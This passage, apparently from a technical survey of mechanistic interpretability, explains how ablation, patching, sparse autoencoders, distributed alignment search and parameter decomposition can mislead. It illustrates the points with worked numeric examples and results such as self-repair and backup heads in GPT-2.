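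To find out why, they measured the direct effect of every layer, resample-ablated one attention layer, and measured the later layers again. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less after the ablation.

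Together the two changes restored about 70% of the lost score when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. Compensation for middle layers was also fairly predictable. The direct effect of layer 23 of 32 explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated, and almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

A toy model from the same work shows why a small total effect is ambiguous. Let $y = x + f$, where a later component computes $f$ after reading $x$. If $f = -x$, the later component cancels $x$, so the output is always 0 and removing $x$ changes nothing. Now suppose $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact, so that $x$ supplies the whole output, but $f$ takes the usual value of $x$ once $x$ is gone. Removing $x$ changes nothing in this case either.

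### Partial repair, and repair that nothing performs

Factual prompts and IOI sentences are narrow tests, and a layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary training text, using up to a million tokens. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

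where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next word and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right word and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the repair was partial and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, later components sometimes compensated for almost none of the lost effect and sometimes overcompensated, so that the network did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect on a token did not predict the effect of ablation.

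Part of the repair required no response from any head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length (a step called LayerNorm in many models). Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the factor falls to some $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. When the scaling factor is the only thing downstream of the head,

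$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole score, and the head supplied only a small part of that score.

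The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the scaling factor fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. They had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, so they advise reading the figure only as a sign that the effect is substantial. Their summary instead describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

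Another part of the self-repair came from what they call erasure neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a word's score and a later neuron, which reads the head's output, subtracts $0.7x$, leaving a net contribution of $0.3x$. If we ablate the head, the subtraction disappears too, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. The measured self-repair is therefore $0.7x$, even though no component has taken over the head's job.

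A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most compensating neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. This neuron often differed between prompts. In the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of tokens. The top neurons were picked after their compensation was measured, and many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions, so the contributions of the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

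Rushing and Nanda also found that "backup" was a misleading name for the IOI heads, which sometimes move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. The heads also began copying names on IOI sentences when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that the backup heads and the name movers respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers, which come earlier, usually remove the signal when they supply the name. This would produce backups without any training pressure to survive damage. It doesn't seem to happen for every task, since the heads that continue repeated sequences showed no obvious self-repair.

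Partial repair interferes less with finding circuits than with measuring importance. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if an ablation understates their importance by half. But on a narrow task such as IOI, repair can be almost complete, and researchers may then miss an important component.

### Finding a backup by first removing what it replaces

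A completely dormant backup has no effect on the output of an intact network. Suppose the output is $q + (1-q)b$, where $q$ is 1 while the main component works and 0 after its removal, and $b$ is the backup's output, which is 1. When $q = 1$, changing $b$ has no effect and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. The same is true of a component that never affects the output. If that component also outputs 1, no score computed from each component's activation, gradient and individual ablation can distinguish it from the backup.

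Conditional co-ablation, a method from 2026, gets around this by ablating every candidate twice. The researcher first ablates candidate $u$ in the intact network, then removes a chosen set of main components $S$ and ablates $u$ again. If $\delta_u$ and $\delta_{u|S}$ are the resulting changes in the output scores, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, the candidate's score is

$$\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

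In the $\max$ example with $a$ as the main component, ablating $b$ has no effect while $a$ is intact but lowers the output by 1 after $a$ is ablated, so $b$ gets a positive score, whereas an irrelevant component gets 0.

With the three name movers as $S$, the method ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small with a ROC-AUC of 0.941. This is the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.603. The best attribution score from the intact network reached 0.815 according to the method's published abstract, but 0.665 according to its detailed results. The completeness figures also differ, though the improvement is large in both versions. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced the incompleteness from 0.75 to 0.21 in the abstract, and from 0.47 to 0.24 in the detailed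 results.

The ranking depended on removing the right components. When the experimenters instead removed three random heads whose removal did the same amount of damage, the score fell to 0.43. But only four of the eight top-ranked heads were documented backups, and a much simpler measure did nearly as well without any ablation. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93, so the real backups are at least slightly active before ablation. The method also requires that the main components are already known. In twelve tests on other sets of heads, its scores usually agreed with direct measurements of repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

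The table breaks down the compensation in GPT-2 small from the same experiments, showing the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference before and after zero-ablating the name movers. MLPs and other parts supply the rest.

| Heads | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the network | 2.57 | 2.29 |

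The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.16, so about half of the compensation came from heads outside the documented set. Before the ablation, the combined effect of those other heads had been to reduce the logit difference. When the experimenters removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could change, so the change in the backups does offset part of the loss.

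### Layers that partly undo the previous layer

Components often work against each other even in intact networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers. If two contributions have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first.

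This is far from what chance would produce. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues then changed the strength of a layer's contribution and found that the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, as with the erasure neurons. This can't explain the backup name movers in GPT-2, because GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi are the two model families without the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason, since both families use it. If so, dropout discourages this kind of compensation, although Wang and colleagues had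 suspected it of causing another kind.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree without any repair

When patching a component has a large effect and ablating it has a small one, self-repair is a natural suspect. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the two can disagree even if nothing in the network responds to the intervention. The proof uses an idealised network whose decision depends on the sign of

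$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x),$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the activation of component $i$, $\beta_i$ is its fixed weight and $s_0$ is everything else. Take two inputs, $A$ and $B$. Patching component $i$ from $A$ into $B$ changes the sum for $B$ by $\beta_i(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B))$. Deleting the component changes it by $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$. Patching measures how much the component differs between the inputs, while deletion measures how far it is from zero on one of them, and neither puts a limit on the other.

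The smallest example has only two components, each with a weight of 1. Both output 1 on $A$ and −½ on $B$, so $s(A) = 2$ and $s(B) = -1$. Patching either component into $B$ gives $1 - ½ = ½$, which flips the decision. Deleting either one leaves −½, so the decision stays the same. Each component is therefore sufficient to change the answer by the patching test, but neither is necessary for it by the deletion test. Conversely, patching a component that outputs 5 on both inputs changes nothing, but deleting it may overturn every decision.

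The result assumes that deleting a component means setting its activation to zero. If we replace the activation with its average over the two inputs, the sum changes by exactly half as much as it does under patching, because the average lies halfway between the two activations. The theorem also assumes that components add up without affecting one another, which is false when a later layer uses an earlier layer's output. Khemais tested the theorem on small transformers with artificial tasks and found that its predictions became less accurate as components interacted more.

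### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components were already responding to the main component before the ablation, usually by pushing against it, and that the ablation merely releases them. Descriptions of self-repair often suggest instead that a backup is idle until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues think earlier researchers couldn't tell these accounts apart because an ablation tests only one altered value of the main component. With only that value and the normal one to compare, a unit that switches on may look the same as one that responds steadily.

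Their solution was to vary the main component's activation by controlled amounts. Take two matched prompts with opposite answers, and let the component's activation be $a$ on the first and $a'$ on the second. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. We want a scale $\lambda$ that reads +1 when the component has its own activation and −1 when it has its partner's. A straight line through those two points is

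$$v = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

since $\lambda = 1$ gives $a$ and $\lambda = -1$ gives $a'$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the dose of any replacement value $v$:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

If the activations are 3 and 1, then $m = 2$, and $\Delta$ is $-2$ for the first prompt and $+2$ for its partner.

| Replacement value | Dose on the first prompt | Dose on its partner |
|---|---|---|
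| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Setting the component to 2 removes the information that separates the prompts. Zero ablation instead gives the first prompt a stronger signal for the wrong answer than the partner prompt has, and it doubles the partner's signal for the right answer. Averaging the results over both prompts therefore combines two opposite effects. The distortion is also larger, relative to the original signal, when the two activations are closer together. With activations of 2.1 and 1.9, zero ablation reverses the first prompt's signal and makes it 20 times as strong. Mean ablation is close to neutral only when the dataset average is close to the midpoint of each pair.

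Ahmad and colleagues applied controlled doses in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. At each dose of these core neurons, the researchers measured how much a later unit $r$ supported the right verdict, by swapping its activation for its value on the partner statement. Between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$ the result was close to

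$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which supports the verdict more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. For one neuron in Qwen, the line gives −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the core's signal removed and −0.63 with the signal inverted. The neuron opposed the verdict in all three conditions, but less each time, and at doses well below −1 it supported the verdict. A researcher who compared the intact model only with one of those extreme doses would have seen opposition turn into support, and might well have concluded that a backup had switched on.

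Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of 81 later units follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The test behind this count checks only whether the slope is reliably different from zero, so it shows that the 68 units respond to the core but not that their responses are linear. To test for linearity, they fitted a line at three doses and used it to predict the responses at two doses in between. The predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Joining the measured points on either side gave better predictions, as did fitting a slightly curved line. The response is therefore smooth and roughly straight, which counts against a sudden switch. Beyond −1, the response flattens out and the formula no longer holds.

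Units whose input weights lined up more closely with the direction in which the core writes also tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is consistent with a connection that exists before any ablation. However, the main experiments cover only one task, and the researchers chose the units because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. The proportion of counterweights may be quite different for other tasks or units.

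They also tested the IOI circuit, using two of the three name movers as the core. Of the ten heads in later layers, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover. Five of the seven were backups, with slopes from −0.02 to −0.13, and two other documented backups had no measurable slope. A negative slope means that a head supports the right answer less when the name movers' signal is strong, not that it opposes the answer in the intact network. The documented backups together contributed 0.57 to the right name in the intact network. When the name movers' signal weakens, the negative name mover seems to oppose the right name less, while most of the backups seem to go from supporting it weakly to supporting it more strongly.

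An experiment from the work on conditional co-ablation also suggests that backups respond gradually. The experimenters reduced the output of the three name movers in steps of a quarter and measured at each step how much the logit difference depended on a typical backup. This dependence rose by almost the same amount each time, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. If the backups had a threshold below which they did nothing, one of those increases should have been much larger than the others. However, the figures are averages over eight heads, and heads with different thresholds could also produce an even rise.

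## Functions spread across many units

Backup heads make ablation hard to interpret because several components can do the same job. A single neuron can also contribute to several jobs, each of which depends on a pattern across many neurons. Ablating such a neuron damages several functions at once without cleanly removing any of them. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of these distributed representations to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others.

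### Two features in two neurons

Suppose a network keeps track of two quantities, $A$ and $B$, with two neurons:

$$n_1 = A + B, \qquad n_2 = A - B.$$

Later layers can recover $A$ as $(n_1+n_2)/2$ and $B$ as $(n_1-n_2)/2$. If $A$ is 4 and $B$ is 2, the neurons output $n_1 = A+B = 6$ and $n_2 = A-B = 2$. Setting $n_1$ to zero makes the later layers compute 1 for $A$ instead of 4, and −1 for $B$ instead of 2. In general, this ablation turns $A$ into $(A-B)/2$ and $B$ into $(B-A)/2$, so each result is half the correct value minus half the other quantity. Zeroing $n_2$ also corrupts both quantities, and neither neuron represents $A$ alone.

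A direction works better. As a vector, the activation is $A(1,1) + B(1,-1)$, and the two directions are at right angles. To remove a direction $u$ of length 1 from an activation $h$, we subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u.$$

If $u$ points along $(1,1)$, the activation $(6, 2)$ becomes $(2, -2)$. The later layers now compute 0 for $A$ and 2 for $B$, so the ablation has removed only $A$.

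### Three features in two neurons

With two neurons, at most two features can have directions at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that are not all at right angles.

Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, at 120 degrees to each other, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the activation is $h = a_1f_1 + a_2f_2 + a_3f_3$, and a later neuron that looks for feature 2 receives

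$$f_2\cdot h = a_2 - \tfrac12 a_1 - \tfrac12 a_3.$$

The last two terms are interference. They are harmless if only one feature is active at a time, because the readout for each inactive feature is then −½, which a ReLU turns into zero. Superposition therefore works well for sparse features, which are usually inactive.

Removing the direction $f_1$ changes the reading of feature 2 to $\tfrac34 a_2 - \tfrac34 a_3$.

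| Contribution to the reading of feature 2 | Before | After removing $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The ablation removes feature 1, but it also lowers the reading for feature 2 from 1 to 0.75 and increases the interference from feature 3. If features 2 and 3 are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.5 before the ablation and 0 after it, because they point in opposite directions along the one remaining dimension. Any change in behaviour therefore combines the loss of feature 1 with the damage to features 2 and 3. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the overlaps can be much smaller, but there are many more of them.

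Subtracting only feature 1's contribution, $a_1f_1$, would be better because it leaves the other two features intact and changes nothing when feature 1 is inactive. To do this, though, the researcher must know $a_1$ on every input, as well as the direction $f_1$.

### Whether selective neurons matter more

Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, and it is tempting to assume that these are the important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, and a 50-layer one for the much larger ImageNet. They scored each unit (a neuron, or a whole channel in the two larger networks) by its class selectivity,

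$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. Then they set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error rose.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing the unit was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where the more selective units mattered less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Units that carry a little information about every class score low on the selectivity index, but Morcos and colleagues got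 similar results with a measure that counts such information. They tested selectivity only for classes.

They used zero as the replacement because the mean did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. The average result for GPT-2 on IOI was the opposite. Presumably a ReLU unit already outputs zero on many images, so later layers often receive that value.

Later experiments weakened the conclusion. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that another group confirmed the result for single units but, when it removed many units together, found signs that selectivity helps. Redundancy could explain the difference. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones.

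Measuring only overall accuracy can also miss what a unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found units that mattered a great deal for a few classes and little for the rest. As a control, the experimenters randomly rotated the activation space and ablated the resulting directions. These directions were less specialised than the real units, so neurons are not just arbitrary axes. However, ablating units and ablating random directions had similar effects on overall accuracy.

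### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, building on decades of work on sparse coding. Its input is an activation vector $x$ from one place in the network. It computes a much longer vector $z$, whose entries (latents) are mostly zero, and tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

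Training minimises the error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while keeping few latents active. It produces a dictionary of directions, the columns $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and an estimate $z_j$ of how strongly each one is present. To ablate a latent, a researcher subtracts $z_jd_j$ from the activation. If the dictionary contains the right directions, this is the subtraction needed in the three-feature example.

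A sparse autoencoder may not recover the features a network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations with 100 entries, each a sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. When some directions appeared far more often than others, as happens in real networks, all four types of autoencoder they tried reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them frequent ones, and the best recovered 43%. A latent from a sparse autoencoder may well be a mixture of features, so ablating it, like ablating a neuron, can disrupt several features at once.

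Nobody knows the true features in real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones. One test measured causal editing, in which changing a few latents should make the model's output place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72, while those whose directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.73.

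"Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a random part of length 0.8 and a learned part of length 0.6, so these autoencoders could still learn a good deal. With completely random directions, the score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders at similar settings. The test therefore distinguishes learned directions from completely random ones, but not from mostly random ones.

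Tests that ablate latents have done worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, two of which ablate latents. In one, the experimenter trains a probe on biased data, such as a set in which all doctors are male, then ablates the latents most associated with gender and checks how much of the bias disappears. In the other, the experimenter ablates the latents whose removal most damages a probe for one class and checks whether probes for other classes still work.

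When the tests ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, which would imply that training made it worse. With 50 latents, repeated runs of the second test on the same autoencoder varied by 23% of the average score. On artificial data with known features, the first test's score was negatively correlated with true quality when it ablated many latents. Chanin concludes that neither test should be used. The most reliable test in the audit measured, without ablation, how well a probe could detect concepts from a few latents.

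The second track of the MIB benchmark tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable, so that changing this part changes the model's behaviour as expected. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder latents did no better on this track than plain neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which, unlike an autoencoder, requires the researcher to specify what to look for.

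### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows, including its intermediate variables. It then looks for a set of directions that carries each variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

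1. Choose a variable in the proposed algorithm and a place in the network where it might be.
2. Apply an invertible map, usually a rotation, to the activation $h$ to get new coordinates $z$. Assign some of the coordinates to the variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Replace the base's coordinates for the variable with the source's, undo the map and let the network finish.
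4. Work out what the proposed algorithm would output if its variable had taken the source's value.
5. Adjust the map by gradient descent so that the two outputs agree more often.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the base has $A=4$ and $B=2$, so the neurons output 6 and 2, and the source has $A=1$ and $B=5$, so they output 6 and −4. Patching the first neuron changes nothing because it outputs 6 in both cases. Patching the second changes both $A$ and $B$. DAS should find a 45-degree rotation that puts $A$ on one coordinate and $B$ on the other. Swapping the $A$ coordinate then gives $A=1$ and $B=2$, so the neurons output 3 and −1.

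The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how well the network's outputs match the algorithm's after such swaps. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a score of 1 for every variable means all the swaps have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. This is a test by patching, but researchers can also use the directions for ablation by replacing the variable's coordinates with their average and leaving the others unchanged.

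In the original version, researchers had to search by hand for the number of coordinates to assign. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that search with a learned mask, which gives each coordinate a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to swap.

A network can get a perfect alignment score for a relation it has not computed. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments on two tasks. One network judged whether two things were equal, and another judged whether one word's meaning implies another's, as "dog" implies "animal". In the second network, the directions for the implication consisted of smaller sets of directions for the identities of the words. Swapping both identities changes the implication too, whether or not the network has computed it yet. The equality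 representation did not divide into identities in this way, which is better evidence that the first network had computed the relation itself.

DAS can find only variables that researchers have already thought of, and a swap can produce the expected output by activating a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use. In a competition based on MIB, methods that used nonlinear functions to map activations to variables improved substantially at locating those variables, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). These more flexible maps can find variables that no rotation would separate, but they make it harder to tell how much of the structure came from the network and how much from the map.

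### Parameter decomposition

Autoencoders and DAS both divide up activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights that compute them. Its inputs are a trained network and a dataset, and its output is a set of simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

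Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in its input and adds that much of the direction $u_c$ to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows superposition. A small extra network predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (can be removed) to 1 (must be kept).

Ablation is part of the training here. At each step, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. It also penalises high values of $g_c$, to label as many subcomponents as possible removable. The output should stay the same under every combination of full and partial removals of those subcomponents. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a sum and another subtracts 5. The sum stays the same if both are removed, but changes if only one is. A test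 that only removed everything unimportant at once could therefore label both unimportant, while this method has to count both as important.

The 2025 version of the method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and added masks chosen by an optimiser to do as much damage as possible. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 at each position in the text.

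A function can be spread across several attention heads. In the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one head attends mostly to the previous token. A researcher would normally ablate that head to study this behaviour, but they ablated subcomponents of the layer's query matrix, which helps determine which tokens its heads attend to. Only one of these ablations greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and the subcomponent it removed had substantial weight in several heads. Ablating the single head would have removed only part of the behaviour, along with anything else that head does.

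The decomposition is less complete than it appears from these numbers. With only the important subcomponents in place, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also had limited resistance to the worst-case masks. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to remove, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the removals made the predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

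Some failure of this kind may be acceptable, since an optimiser can add up tiny leftover effects that would never matter together in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough. But the type of removal matters when testing circuits. They found a set of 14 subcomponents that correctly predicted a closing angle bracket when everything else was removed. When the other subcomponents were partly removed in a harmful combination, the set failed completely.

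Results on larger models are less encouraging. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compares the 2026 method, VPD, with the paper's own alternative, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three models. ASPD trains a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together, so that each piece of the matrix is active only when a matching feature is active. It also learns from the matrix's output instead of the whole network's.

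In the first comparison, a language model saw five text excerpts, four of which activate the same piece, and had to pick out the one that did not belong. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In the second, Cao and colleagues removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature, measured how far the change was confined to that feature, and divided the result by the same measurement for randomly chosen pieces.

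| Model | Odd one out, VPD | Odd one out, ASPD | Targeted removal against random, VPD | Targeted removal against random, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were no easier to interpret than chance, and removing selected pieces was no more precise than removing random ones. A rival group ran this test on isolated matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed almost a whole network at once. ASPD also has an easier task, because it doesn't require unimportant pieces to be removable in any combination. Even ASPD's best removals were far from precise. On Qwen, the change in the chosen feature was about a twentieth of the change in the others.

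### Training networks whose functions are easier to separate

All these methods try to untangle a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained networks at OpenAI to be less tangled from the start. In an ordinary network, almost every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Even a recurrent network with 432 parameters is hard to analyze when all its neurons feed one another. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections, which made it harder to spread a concept across many neurons.

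Gao and colleagues trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network mean-ablated. The circuits had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. By this measure, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary, though Gao and colleagues caution that mean ablation is an imperfect test.

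The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks of either kind. Another neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

A circuit for closing nested lists led to a more demanding test. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An ablation could not have provided this evidence about what the circuit computes.

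Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Making a model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. The three circuits the researchers studied by hand were ones that looked simple.

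In follow-up work, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues studied dense models by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Changing a second signal, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

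## Interventions that put a network into states it never reaches by itself

Ablation, patching and DAS can all leave a network with a combination of activations that no real input produces. Its output may then come from a route that it never uses in normal operation.

For a given layer and set of inputs, let $h(x)$ be the layer's activation vector on input $x$. The natural activations are all the vectors $h(x)$ that these inputs produce, and any other vector is off-distribution. The definition depends on the inputs, so an activation that is natural for English text in general can be off-distribution for IOI sentences. Researchers can collect only a sample of the natural activations, so they have to estimate where the set ends.

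### A neuron that fires only after an ablation

Suppose a network receives a number $x$, which is always 1, 2 or 3. Two neurons, $p$ and $q$, both output $x$. A third neuron and the output are

$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(q - p), \qquad y = q - 3r.$$

$p$ equals $q$ on every real input, so $r$ is inactive and $y = x$. The table shows the output after a researcher replaces $p$ with a constant.

| $x$ | Normal output | $p$ set to 0 | $p$ set to 2 (its mean) | $p$ set to 3 |
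|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 0 | 3 |

$p$ supplies no information that $q$ doesn't also supply. It only has to be large enough to keep $r$ from firing. Zero ablation makes $r$ fire on every input, which ruins the output and makes $p$ look essential. Replacing $p$ with the constant 3, which optimal ablation could find, keeps $r$ from firing and does no damage.

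Mean ablation causes a less obvious problem. When $x$ is 3, it gives $p = 2$ and $q = 3$. Each neuron often outputs its value, but the two values never occur together without the ablation, and the mismatch makes $r$ fire.

### How far common interventions stray

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, November 2025) first proves that swapping individual neurons' activations between inputs must sometimes produce off-distribution activations, unless the neurons' natural values can occur in every combination. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on its edge. Combining the first neuron's value from $(1, 0)$ with the second neuron's value from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Neurons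 whose activations are correlated usually can't take every combination of values either.

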